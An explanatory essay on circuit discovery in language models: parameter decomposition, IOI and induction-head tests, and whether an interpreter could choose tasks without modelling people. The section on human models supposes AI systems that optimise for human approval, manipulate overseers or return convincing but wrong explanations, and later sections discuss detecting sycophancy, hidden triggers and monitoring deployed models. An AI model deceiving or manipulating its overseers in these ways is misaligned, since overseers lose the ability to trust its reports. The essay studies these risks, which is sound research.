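The method needs no metric, but choosing its inputs is still a way of specifying a task. Vigouroux and Sharkey call it "fundamentally *unsupervised*" because the user supplies only inputs, with no metric or assumption about the task. But when they prepared the CSS data, they removed the comments from the code to avoid picking up mechanisms for ordinary language. To do this, they had to judge what belongs to CSS, much as researchers have to decide which prompts belong to IOI.

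The chosen inputs also determine how finely the method divides the model. On the four-layer model, the two import prompts gave 77 parts, whereas the same prompts involve 1,708 parts in the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that two parts of the same matrix can merge if they always act together, at constant strength, on the chosen inputs. For example, both prompts contain "import", so a part that responds to this word and a part that responds to Python code in general would never act separately. Adding a sentence about importing fruit could separate them. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore advise users to choose data that divides the parts "at the desired granularity", which a person has to decide.

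Without the stream of ordinary text, the parts depend even more on the chosen inputs. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried this on the two import prompts in the 12-layer model. The parts reproduced the model's predictions on those prompts, but removing any part had large side effects on other text. The two prompts had left most of each part's behaviour unconstrained.

Both full and targeted decomposition can also miss redundant mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce an output, a method that keeps as few parts as possible may discard one of them. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a small network to copy a number using either of two attention layers, and the decomposition missed many of the relevant parts. They found preliminary signs of the same fault in the CSS decomposition. The backup heads for IOI in GPT-2 small could be missed for the same reason, since they matter only when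 the usual copying heads fail.

### Finding IOI among 442,368 parts

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, take a different approach to larger models. They tie every part of the weights to a feature of the model's activations, so that a part is active exactly when its feature is. Their training objective has two main terms:

L = ‖output of W − output of the active parts‖² + λ · ‖activations − reconstruction from the features‖²

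An average of 32 features can be active per token. The first term compares the outputs of a single matrix, so the method doesn't have to trace a change's effect on the predictions through all the later layers. Cao and colleagues drop two of VPD's requirements, that the parts add up to the original weights and that the unneeded ones can be removed in any combination. Both had given mixed or worse results in their tests, but without them the method has less protection against parts that reproduce the outputs by computing them differently from the model.

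They decomposed all 72 weight matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts and looked for the IOI circuit, using the prompt about Mary, John and the store. In an induction head in layer 5, one part responds to names and another responds to tokens that follow names. Removing both parts suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. In a layer 3 head, a part responds to repeated names and tokens. Both heads send information to a head in layer 8, which makes the copying heads attend less to "John". Removing two parts of the layer 8 head largely suppressed its attention to the repeated name.

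The training used no prompts written for IOI and no information about the circuit, but the analysis began with the heads that Wang and colleagues had already identified and looked inside them for parts with matching roles. This is good evidence that the decomposition agrees with earlier work and adds detail to it, though much weaker evidence that someone who had never heard of IOI would have found the circuit among 442,368 parts. A harder test would start from the parts that interact most strongly anywhere in the model and check whether the IOI heads emerge as a group.

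Cao and colleagues also compared their method with VPD on one matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four passages that activated one part and one passage that activated a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

| Model | Cao and colleagues' method | VPD | VPD, ignoring importances below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% | 53% |
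| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% | 22% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% | 26% |

On the two larger models, VPD's parts were barely more coherent than chance. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to VPD, because Cao and colleagues used the same sparsity settings for all three models, while Bushnaq and colleagues warn that these settings usually need tuning for each model. But adjusting the sparsity penalty automatically did not help. There is no good evidence yet that VPD works on models much larger than the one it was developed on.

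### Are the remaining choices like a prompt template?

A method with no task still needs data, a way to measure changes in the output and a definition of simplicity. People made all three choices for VPD, as they did for the IOI template. VPD uses the text the model was trained on, compares the model's predictions for the next token, and favors few, rank-one, rarely needed parts. Unlike the IOI template, these choices can be stated without drawing on knowledge of people, and a program could apply them to any language model without information about the text's subject.

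Of the choices that remain, the choice of data is the most like choosing prompts by hand. The Pile consists of things people wrote, and the decomposition reflects them, with parts for femaleness and for closing brackets. The model learned from the same text, so a description of its weights that left out gender would be incomplete, and finding such parts doesn't mean the method imposed the concepts on the model. The mixture of texts still matters because the frequency term favors splitting parts that the model uses often. A collection with more CSS would tend to produce a finer division of the CSS mechanisms. The two import prompts show how strong such effects can be in an extreme case, but Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their model only on the Pile, so nobody knows how much the parts would change with another broad collection.

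The measure of output change is less of a concern, because the model was trained to predict the next token and KL divergence compares such predictions without needing a right answer. But the choice of measure still matters. KL divergence counts a change inside the model only if the predictions change too, while Cao and colleagues' objective counts changes at the output of each matrix, and the two methods find different parts.

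Simplicity is the least settled of the three. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they have no principled measure of how simple a part is and no reason to think their penalties are the best ones. Human judgement also influenced their method indirectly. They added the frequency term partly because some parts seemed to be involved in two unrelated computations, and people had judged them unrelated by looking at the examples. A language model judging whether passages belong together, as in the odd-one-out test, applies a similar standard. If researchers adjust a method until its parts look coherent to such judges, human concepts shape the result even though no one has named a task. Researchers could instead tune the method by the two measures Bushnaq and colleagues treat as most important, the number of needed parts and resistance to adversarial removal. Neither requires anyone to understand the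 text, although someone must decide how to trade one against the other.

These choices are therefore more like choosing the graph and ablation in ordinary circuit discovery than choosing the prompts. They affect which parts the method returns, but people make them once for the whole model, without having to pick a behaviour to study.

Parameter decomposition can also work without a designed contrast. The hypothetical model with format, repetition and copying components would depend on all three for the prompt about Mary and John, so a decomposition would include them all. It would also show where else in the dataset the model depends on each one. The format component would matter wherever a name is likely to come next, and the repetition component only where a name has already occurred twice. Comparing where each component matters shows which one is specific to repeated names, if the dataset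 contains enough sentences of both kinds.

What VPD doesn't supply is a way to get from parts to whole circuits without choosing a prompt. The closest attempt is a procedure Bushnaq and colleagues use to group parts that the model tends to need together. It looks for the grouping with the shortest description:

cost = Σ sᵢ · ( log₂ k + α · rᵢ ), summed over all groups i,

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of positions at which the model needs group i, rᵢ is the number of parts in it, and α is a constant. Suppose there are about 1,000 groups, so that log₂ k is about 10. Two single parts that the model needs at the same 100 positions cost 2,000 + 200α separately and 1,000 + 200α as one group, so they merge. If the model never needs them at the same position, merging raises the cost from 2,000 + 200α to 2,000 + 400α, and they stay apart.

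This calculation uses no prompt or behaviour, so the groups are candidate circuits found without anyone choosing a task. However, Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used these groups and did not tune α carefully. The procedure also considers only parts that the model needs at the same token position, so it could miss the connection between the parts of an induction head that search for an earlier token and the parts that mark that token, because they act at different positions.

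## Which algorithms can be found with tests that use no human content?

Researchers can find some attention heads by feeding a model random tokens and checking where each head attends. The heads found this way also matter on ordinary text. They implement simple algorithms, such as copying whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token.

A test uses no human content if it doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. One way to check is to ask whether its instructions would still make sense if every token in the vocabulary were swapped for another at random, so that "Mary" became "seven" and a comma became "river". A test on random tokens passes because it can use any tokens, but indirect object identification (IOI) fails because its instructions require names. Tests on ordinary text are an intermediate case, because people wrote the text but nobody picked it to bring out a particular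 behaviour.

### The repeated-sequence test

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token and raise that token's logit. Sequence completion relies on the same rule, and its circuits transferred in all nine pairs that Rai and colleagues tested.

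Suppose A, B and C are three random tokens and the model reads A B C A B C. The table shows where three kinds of head should attend from each token in the second half.

| Current token | Induction head | Previous-token head | Duplicate-token head |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (position 4) | B (position 2) | C (position 3) | A (position 1) |
| B (position 5) | C (position 3) | A (position 4) | B (position 2) |
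| C (position 6) | A (position 4) | B (position 5) | C (position 3) |

If a head gives its induction targets attention weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its induction score is the average, 0.8. A head that spreads its attention evenly would give them 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6, for a score of about 0.21. The other two scores come from the same run, using the targets in the other columns.

Six tokens are too few for a real test. A head that always attends two positions back would get a perfect induction score on this sequence without comparing any tokens, so the length of the repeated sequence has to vary. Longer sequences also lower the score a head can get by spreading its attention. Olsson and colleagues drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeated them four times, and averaged the score over ten such sequences.

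They measured copying separately. They converted the head's output into its effect on every token's logit and calculated what share of the total increase went to the attended token. This matters because a head could attend to the right token without copying it.

On ordinary text, a head might attend to an earlier word just because that word could plausibly come next. Random tokens rule out this simpler explanation of the attention pattern. No token in a random sequence is more plausible than any other, so the head's attention must depend on the repetition.

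*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still uses the test. It counts every head with an induction score above 0.3 and finds 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters. Models with a separate, built-in copying mechanism have only four, although they copy random sequences better. The test detects only one way of copying, so a model with a low count may still be able to copy.

Heads that score well on random tokens also matter for tasks that people care about. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), removing the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest scores harmed the models' ability to learn from examples in the prompt much more than removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

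But a head with a high score may also do things the test doesn't measure. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research replaced the attention patterns of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions. Attending only to the previous token recovered 99% of the loss that a previous-token head accounted for. For induction heads, attending to exact matches of a single token, or to the first token in the text, recovered about 65%. Matching two tokens in a row added another 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained.

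### Scores computed from the weights

Some tests don't use any tokens. An attention head has a matrix W_QK that determines which tokens it attends to and a matrix W_OV that determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues used these to measure how far a later head relies on an earlier one when it chooses where to attend:

K-composition = ‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / ( ‖W_QK‖ × ‖W_OV‖ )

W_QK belongs to the later head and W_OV to the earlier one. The norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. K stands for "key", the information about each token that a head compares with its query to determine how much to attend to that token. Similar scores exist for the query and for the information that a head copies.

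Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers and the earlier head wrote only to the first. The score is 1 if the later head reads its keys from only the first number, 0 if it reads them from only the second, and 1/√2, or about 0.71, if it reads both equally.

Even unrelated matrices overlap a little, so Elhage and colleagues subtracted the score they would expect from random matrices of the same shape. In the adjusted scores for a two-layer model with no MLP blocks, several second-layer heads stood out as reading from one first-layer head that attends mainly to the previous token, and these second-layer heads were the induction heads. A software bug had affected the published scores. The corrected scores show more connections between heads, but they still show the link to the previous-token head.

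K-composition shows that one head reads another's output, but not how it uses that information. To test for copying, Elhage and colleagues combined W_OV with the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and vectors to logits. The resulting matrix shows how attending to each token affects the logit of every token. If its eigenvalues are mostly positive, the head tends to raise the logit of whatever token it attends to. A copying score can be calculated by dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values, so eigenvalues of 3, 2 and −1 give 4/6, or 0.67. This score and a similar one for matching tokens together separated the induction heads from the rest.

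These scores are harder to use in larger models because MLP blocks also change the information that passes between heads, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behaviour instead. Their own weight-based score for matching also needed a passage of text to identify which earlier heads attend to the previous token.

### Generic heads in ordinary text

Ferrando and Voita looked for heads that are important in general, by tracing information flow through Llama 2-7B on 1,000 sentences of web text. They found two common types in the process:

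- A previous-token head takes more than half of its influence from the token just before the current one, in at least 70% of cases. Almost all such heads were by far the most important in their layers.
- A subword-merging head combines the pieces of a word that spans several tokens. In at least 70% of cases, a later piece takes more than half of the head's influence from earlier pieces of the same word. The head has almost no effect on the first piece, which has nothing to merge with.

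Ranking the heads by importance required no human-labeled text, but the two descriptions of what heads do came from earlier research on machine translation. Ferrando and Voita checked whether any heads in Llama 2 fit these descriptions and left the functions of other important heads to future work.

They also found a pattern they had no description for. When they plotted tokens by which components mattered most, a small group stood apart, and 823 of its 826 members were the first full stop in a text. In most layers, the attention heads and MLP blocks contributed almost nothing at these positions, and the full stop played much the same role for later tokens as the marker that begins a text. This happened even with the full stop in "St. Thomas", which doesn't end a sentence. People are very unlikely to write a prompt template to look for this, and a test on random tokens could easily miss it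 too, because a short random sequence is unlikely to contain a full stop.

Tests on ordinary text can also miss relevant attention heads, since a ranking based on web text would put some of the heads that Llama 2 uses for addition near the bottom.

### Responses to changes in the data

Susceptibilities, which Gordon and colleagues used to cluster tokens, can also be used to group attention heads. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, start with a small change to the training data. If q is the original mixture of text and q′ is some other text, such as computer code, the changed mixture is

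q_h = (1 − h) · q + h · q′.

A head's susceptibility is the rate at which a measure of that head changes as h rises from 0. The measure here is how much the loss rises when only that head's weights change. This rate equals a covariance of the kind Gordon and colleagues computed, so finding it doesn't require retraining the model. The text q′ can be as narrow as one token in one context.

Baker and colleagues used a two-layer model with 3 million parameters, eight attention heads per layer and no MLP blocks. They computed susceptibilities for 20,000 tokens from each of several text collections and applied principal component analysis to each layer. The largest component accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head and seemed to reflect where words begin and end.

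The next component was positive for all five heads that an earlier study had placed in the induction circuit (two induction heads and three first-layer heads that support them) and negative for the other eleven. If coin flips had decided the signs, a split this clean in both layers would occur about once in 16,000 tries. The pattern also appeared in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starts.

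This is good evidence that a method can separate a known circuit from other heads without a task. However, the component accounted for only 1.83% of the variation in the first layer and 0.39% in the second, and to recognise it as the circuit, Baker and colleagues also needed labels from earlier ablation experiments and six patterns that they had defined themselves. One of these, the induction pattern, is a pair of tokens that occurs twice in a text although the second token rarely follows the first elsewhere. That definition needs no human concepts, but others, such as the start of a word or a closing bracket, depend on conventions of writing. Without the labels and patterns, a researcher would have had two groups of heads without knowing what either group does.

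*Patterning* (2026) supports the link between these responses and the data. When researchers suppressed induction patterns in the training text, the model's susceptibilities for those patterns almost vanished.

Gordon and colleagues found that Pythia-14M responds differently to the same token in different roles, such as an asterisk for multiplication and one that marks italics. Clustering the responses gave 510 clusters in that model but only 241 to 358 in larger Pythia models. The researchers suggest that sampling altered weights becomes harder in larger models and that responses to more patterns blur together. They relied on a language model to label the clusters and on people to check the labels.

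In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) tested related measures on Pythia-1B. They first used interventions to find a circuit for matching brackets. Then, at 154 points during training, they measured how sharply the model's predictions changed when they altered each component's weights. Changes in this sensitivity tended to accompany changes in the component's causal effect, with a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, but this correlation largely reflected a trend shared by the whole model. They note that such measures can't by themselves identify which computation has changed.

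### Models trained on one formal task

Small networks trained on a single formal task avoid the problem of choosing prompts. For example, a network that adds two numbers modulo 113 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7) has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. A researcher can run all of them, so nobody has to decide which prompts represent the task. The researcher can also average a component's output over all inputs, which gives a natural value to substitute when ablating that component. Because the network only does modular addition, any component that affects its answers is part of how it adds.

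Someone still has to choose the units and the ablation. Even in the compiled transformers, whose tasks were fully specified, the correct circuit depended on which ablation was used.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) tested stochastic parameter decomposition, the predecessor of VPD, on a formal task. They trained a two-layer transformer with one head per layer on random tokens, with a special marker at a random position and again at the end. The model has to output the token that followed the first marker. For D S G B F S, with S as the marker, the answer is G.

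The expected solution has two steps. In the first layer, G attends to the marker before it and records that it follows a marker. In the second layer, the final marker uses this record to attend to G and copies it. Each layer has a query, a key and a value matrix. The decomposition needed only one part for each of five of these matrices, but 11 for the second layer's value matrix. Christensen and Smith think that matrix needed more because it has to carry the identity of the answer, which can be any of 128 tokens.

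The parts were active at the positions where the two steps require them. For example, the model needed the second layer's query part only at the final marker and its key part only at the answer. The first layer matched the original model less closely, with attention patterns diverging by 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second layer. Because Christensen and Smith designed the task so that only induction could solve it, the result shows that the method can recover a known mechanism, but not that it can discover an unknown one.

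When they moved to GPT-2 small, they had to choose prompts again, and they decomposed the model on two sentences saying that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token inputs, far too many to run. Most of these would be gibberish, and the rest involve many behaviours that share the same components, so picking out one behaviour requires choosing some inputs over others.

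Giving a language model a formal task doesn't remove this difficulty, as the bracket experiment by Ji and colleagues shows. The right closing bracket is always the partner of the most recent bracket still open, yet Pythia-1B was right only 59.5% of the time. In 77% of its errors, it predicted another opening bracket, which was often a legal continuation. Among the four closing brackets alone, it ranked the right one first at 86% of positions. Part of its low score therefore came from the difference between the task the researchers set and what the model had learned to do, which was to continue text. A network trained only to match brackets would not have this difference.

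### Could a search have found the induction test?

The repeated-sequence test has no human content, but people thought of it only after they had seen the pattern in human text. Elhage and colleagues noticed that certain attention heads kept attending to earlier copies of the next word in the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. They then tried repeated random tokens as a harder test of their explanation.

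A program could plausibly have found the same test by trying simple transformations of random sequences, such as repeating them, reversing them or substituting tokens, and checking which transformations improve the model's predictions. If GPT-2 small reads independent random tokens, each equally likely, its average loss can't be lower than the natural logarithm of 50,257, or about 10.8. If the sequence then repeats, a model with induction heads can predict the second copy with a much lower loss. The program could identify repetition from this large drop without any information about induction heads.

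The program would next have to find the heads responsible. A sequence of arbitrary symbols has only two kinds of structure, which are the order of the tokens and which of them are the same. This keeps the list of candidate rules short. For a head that attends from position i to position j, many of them have the form

token at (j + a) = token at (i + b),

where a and b are small whole numbers. Setting both to 0 gives the duplicate-token rule, while a = −1 and b = 0 gives the induction rule. With a from −2 to 2 and b from −2 to 0, there are 15 rules. Adding five fixed distances, one of which is the previous-token rule, makes 20. Testing them on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 2,880 scores, which is a trivial amount of computation.

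Exact repetition doesn't distinguish all these rules. In A B C A B C, the second B should attend to C whether the rule is to attend to the token after an earlier B or to the token two places after an earlier A. Substitution can separate these rules. In A B C D E B, the last B follows E instead of A, so only the first rule still points to C. The program could then ablate the heads that fit a rule and check whether the model still predicts repeated sequences. Finding induction heads therefore doesn't seem to require knowledge of people, even though people found them first. The program's author would still have to decide to study attention heads and to start with short rules.

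A search like this would miss a lot, including matches between tokens that are similar but not identical. Olsson and colleagues argue that some induction heads also make such matches, and that in translation a head might match a word with its equivalent in another language. Random sequences contain few related tokens, so the test would show only matches between identical ones. The program could test for some of the other matches by replacing a token with the one whose vector in the model is most similar. Nobody would have to list synonyms, although the vectors themselves reflect how people use words.

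Tests that use no human content can also miss algorithms that handle longer patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that "the" can come before many different nouns in a text, so a model can't predict the next noun just from what followed "the" earlier and has to use more of the context. A program could generate random sequences with nested or hierarchical patterns, but the number of possible patterns grows quickly with their length, and most wouldn't match anything the model has learned.

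Rules about particular tokens are harder still. Nested brackets have a formal structure, but ")" closes "(" only by convention, and a program with no information about writing would have to search about 2.5 billion ordered pairs of tokens. Data from ordinary text can narrow the search. In the analysis by Baker and colleagues, the third component gave some weight to closing brackets and to heads that earlier work had linked to bracket matching. This result was less clear than the one for the second component, which identified the induction circuit.

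The search would find only part of the IOI circuit. It could find the heads that detect a repeated token, since they respond to random tokens too, but not the mechanism that predicts a name after "gave a drink to". It also would not find the features that connect Dallas with Texas, or any mechanism for agreeing with a user's opinion, because these depend on what the words mean.

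## Could an interpreter without human models choose the tasks itself?

An interpreter without a human model could probably find some tasks by itself, because it can measure which changes to a text alter a model's output without knowing what the text means. But it could not tell which of those tasks matter to people. Nobody has reported building such an interpreter. Most systems that now choose prompts or research questions automatically use language models, so they still rely on a human model even though no person makes the choice.

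### Why avoid human models?

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant imagine an AI system that designs the transit network of a new city. Engineers test it on invented data and find that its designs look sensible. A design that looks good probably is good if the system has no information about what people find convincing. But if the system has learned to predict human approval, looking good is weaker evidence of quality, because the system may have found designs that people approve of but that don't work well. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this with a student who studies old exam papers instead of the subject, which makes the student's marks a worse measure of what they know.

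Kumar and Garrabrant want the people who check a system's work to act as independent auditors. Leaving out human models does not make the audit fully independent, because if engineers reject every design that looks odd and repair the system until its designs look right, they also select for designs that look right. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this a weaker pressure because it acts only when engineers revise the system, whereas a system that predicts approval can optimise for approval every time it runs.

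They also argue that systems without human models fail less dangerously. If a programming error reversed the sign of its objective, a system meant to solve abstract puzzles would probably solve them badly, while one meant to satisfy human preferences might work towards the outcomes people most want to avoid.

The audit argument applies directly to interpreters. Researchers accept an explanation of a circuit partly because it makes sense to them. An interpreter that could predict what makes sense to researchers might return a convincing but wrong explanation of how a circuit works.

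Kumar and Garrabrant concede that systems without human models may be hard to use. People can rarely state everything they want from a task, and a system that models them can infer what they left out. Even an abstract task contains some information about the person who set it, as a puzzle does about its designer.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a more specific version of the idea, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use interpretability tools to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else. Such a model could still be very valuable, for example in curing diseases, but Hubinger writes that it "can't be used to do alignment work", because its safety depends on never reasoning about people, including how to align AI systems with them.

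Part of circuit discovery needs no model of people. Once somebody has supplied a network, pairs of prompts and a metric, searching for a small faithful subgraph is a mathematical problem, and ACDC and edge attribution patching are methods for doing it. Deciding what the circuit means is harder to separate from human knowledge. Under the STEM AI proposal, for example, someone has to be able to recognise thoughts about people in the model's internal values to confirm that it has none.

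### Human oversight as a source of human models

Oversight can give a system information about people that its task doesn't require. If people check only results, such as whether a proof is valid, their feedback reveals little about them. If they also judge how the system reached its results, the feedback shows which kinds of reasoning people approve of. That feedback could be the source of most of what a physics system learns about people, but it would add little for a system that writes advertisements, which already learns about people from its task.

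Whether the benefits of oversight outweigh this drawback depends partly on how well overseers can recognise manipulation. An overseer who finds a physics system modelling people knows that something is wrong. If the system is supposed to model people, the overseer has to work out whether it is doing so to help or manipulate them, which is much harder. This favours keeping human models out. But a system that gets no feedback on its reasoning may come to reason in ways nobody understands, and a very capable one might learn about people anyway if that served its goals.

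A program can compute a circuit's size, its faithfulness and how well it transfers to new prompts. Circuit search can therefore rely mostly on these measurements, without a person telling the interpreter whether a circuit makes sense.

### Taking the IOI task apart

Choosing the IOI task involved several decisions, which depend on people to different degrees. The table shows what a program could get from the model's outputs and internal values, and what it would have to know about language or people.

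| Choice | Available from the model | Needs knowledge of language | Needs knowledge of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which tokens are interchangeable | Tokens that can replace "Mary" with a predictable effect on the output | That these tokens are names | That names refer to people |
| Which positions play the same role | Positions where a change strongly affects the output | That they hold a subject or an indirect object | Nothing |
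| Which substitution flips the answer | Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" | Why the new answer is good English | That people rarely hand things to themselves |
| Which answers to compare | The model's top prediction before and after the substitution | That a reader would call one of them right | Nothing |
| What "giving" means | Verbs that can replace "gave" without changing the answer | That these verbs take a giver, a gift and a recipient | What it is to own something and give it away |
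| Why anyone cares | How often the mechanism affects predictions | That the sentence has a known grammatical analysis | What researchers find interesting or worrying |

A program could find interchangeable tokens by replacing "Mary" with other tokens and checking what the model predicts. If the model predicts "Anna" when "Anna" is in that position, and "Paul" when "Paul" is, the program can group the two tokens. It should also compare how the model computes each prediction, because letters can replace names in these prompts too, but Rai and colleagues found that the circuits for names and letters don't transfer to each other.

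The IOI prompts also come in several templates, so the same role can appear at different positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) note that Wang and colleagues identified five token roles by hand, including the two mentions of the repeated name and the end of the prompt. A program could find influential positions with a score that Haklay and colleagues use for another purpose. The program would multiply each token's vector by the gradient of the metric, convert the sizes of the results into shares that add up to 1, and keep every token whose share exceeds 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. For the 14-token prompt about Mary and John, the cut-off would be about 7%.

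Searching for a substitution that flips the answer takes more computation. With GPT-2 small's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 704,000 ways to replace one token in this prompt. Searching only for copies of tokens within the prompt takes far less, since there are at most 14 × 13 = 182 possible edits. One of them copies "Mary" over the second "John", so the prompt ends with "Mary gave a drink to" and the expected answer becomes "John". This edit can be described as copying the token at position 2 to position 10. That description uses no names, so it would still apply after a random swap of the vocabulary, unlike the IOI task as people describe it.

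This edit also supplies a metric. If the model's top prediction changes from "Mary" to "John", the program can use the same logit difference as Wang and colleagues. This doesn't require identifying the correct answer, so the program could investigate a consistent mistake in the same way.

The resulting contrast differs from theirs. One name occurs twice in both prompts, so a component that detects only that some name is repeated has the same output on both and is left out of the circuit. The corrupted prompts with three unrelated names would keep it in. The model's statistics don't make either contrast the right one, but a program could run both and report two circuits.

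The program could also find that "handed" works like "gave", or that the mechanism doesn't depend on a verb of giving at all, but not why a linguist would want to know this.

### A procedure without a human model

A complete procedure could combine these edits with methods that researchers have already tried separately:

1. Sample passages from a large collection of text and pick positions where the model clearly prefers one next token.
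2. Trace each prediction with zero or average values in place of corrupted prompts, and group predictions by the components and connections that contributed to them.
3. Edit the passages in each group, by copying tokens within a passage or substituting tokens that the model represents similarly. Keep the edits that change the model's top prediction.
4. Look for editing rules that work across most of the group, and prefer those that disturb the fewest internal values.
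5. Use each rule to generate corrupted prompts and the two competing answers to define a metric, then run an ordinary circuit search.
6. Test the circuits on new passages, and merge those that transfer to each other's prompts.
7. Rank the circuits by their effect on the model's predictions.

The threshold for a clear preference has to be fairly low. The 90% cut-off that Michaud and colleagues used would exclude most IOI prompts, on which GPT-2 small's average probability for the right name is only 49%.

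The rule about disturbing few internal values is needed because many uninteresting edits also change the prediction. Replacing the final "to" with a full stop would stop the model from predicting a name, but it would also change the grammar and everything that depends on it. In the hypothetical three-component model, the "Sally" prompt changes one component and the recipe changes all three, so a program following this rule would choose "Sally". The rule therefore favors narrow contrasts and would tend to miss general components, such as the one for format. A program could offset this by also reporting circuits found with zero ablation.

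CircuitKIT, the toolkit described in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026), already grades a dataset before a search. Among other things, it checks that clean and corrupted prompts have the same number of tokens, that each answer is a single token, that the logit difference is large enough to study, and that the model usually answers correctly. Instead of checking for correct answers, an interpreter without a human model could check that the model answers consistently.

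A program can even test whether two attention heads do the same job without describing that job. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, swap the weights of two heads and measure how much the model's predictions change:

distance(h₁, h₂) = ½ · ( √JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV )

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term comes from swapping the weights that determine where the heads attend, and the second from swapping the weights that determine what they copy. If the heads are interchangeable, both terms are close to 0.

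Haklay and colleagues used these distances to score the groups of heads that earlier researchers had reported. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are close to others in their group and far from heads outside it. The published IOI groups in GPT-2 small scored 0.21, compared with −0.28 for random groups. On a task about coloured objects, the published groups scored only 0.02, so the test supports some human groupings much better than others.

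For the final ranking, a simple measure would be

priority = f · ΔL,

where f is the share of tokens at which the model relies on the circuit, and ΔL is the average rise in loss at those tokens when the circuit is ablated. A circuit that matters at one token in 100 and raises the loss there by 0.5 scores 0.005. One that matters at one token in 20,000 and raises the loss by 4 scores 0.0002. The first ranks 25 times higher, even if it only places commas and the second writes threats. Ranking by ΔL alone would favour rare but decisive circuits, but it would also bring up thousands of memorised phrases.

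### Would human text teach the interpreter about people?

The passages in such a search come from people, and so does nearly everything the model has learned. Hubinger discusses a related proposal called microscope AI, in which people examine a predictive model to learn about the world instead of letting it act. The proposal relies on the fact that studying a model also provides information about its training data. An interpreter that studies a language model in this sense studies human writing indirectly. For instance, a circuit for agreeing with users contains information about what users like to hear.

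Hiding the words from the interpreter would do little to stop it from learning about people. Language models also receive text only as numbers, and they learned about people from the patterns in those numbers. Shuffling the vocabulary leaves those patterns intact, much as a simple substitution cipher does.

Whether the interpreter acquires a human model depends more on how much it learns from what it finds. ACDC carries nothing over from one search to the next. Its output may contain information about people, but the algorithm cannot use that information to predict what they will do or approve of. A fixed program that followed the seven steps above could not do so either, so the objection applies little to it.

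The objection is much stronger against an interpreter that learns. A large neural network trained to explain other networks would probably learn regularities in human text if they helped it find circuits. Developers could train it on artificial networks instead, such as the compiled Tracr models. Kumar and Garrabrant similarly write that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. But the interpreter would eventually have to work on a real language model. Its developers could stop it from learning during that work and erase its memory afterwards, but it would still be able to run a network that models people very well. With an interpreter this capable, developers can realistically aim only to reduce human modelling.

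### Behaviours defined by human concepts

Even a perfect search would find dependencies between inputs and outputs, whereas people worry about behaviours such as bias, flattery and deception. Haklay and colleagues' gender-bias task shows the difference. In one of its sentences, "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", "she" must be the doctor. The researchers kept prompts on which the model wrongly chooses the other person because of a stereotype about the profession.

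A search could find that exchanging "she" and "he" in a sentence about a nurse changes the model's answer. It would find the same effect in a sentence about a king and a queen, where the pronoun does show which of them is meant. To classify only the first case as bias, an interpreter has to know that a nurse can be a man but a queen can't.

The same problem arises with sycophancy. A program could notice that the model's answer changes when the user's stated opinion changes, but the answer also changes when a user supplies useful information or asks for a particular answer. Calling the change sycophantic requires judging whether the opinion was a good reason to change the answer. An unrelated contrast doesn't replace that judgement. When Saadatinia and colleagues used Wikipedia text as the contrast, they found a circuit that had no effect on sycophancy.

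Some safety problems are easier to describe formally. A hidden trigger, for example, is a short string that changes a model's behaviour wherever it appears. A program could look for strings with unusually large effects across unrelated passages without knowing what the strings mean. It could also look for circuits that reproduce long stretches of training text word for word. These useful cases cover only a small part of what safety researchers want to detect.

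### Are circuits without names any use?

The search would return circuits labelled only by numbers, editing rules and lists of passages. These circuits could still help engineers compare two versions of a model. If circuit 4,017 accounts for twice as many predictions after further training, they know to examine it first. A monitor could also raise an alarm when a deployed model relies on a combination of circuits that it never used in testing. A person would still have to examine each case to judge whether the change is harmful, but would no longer have to guess in advance which task to study.

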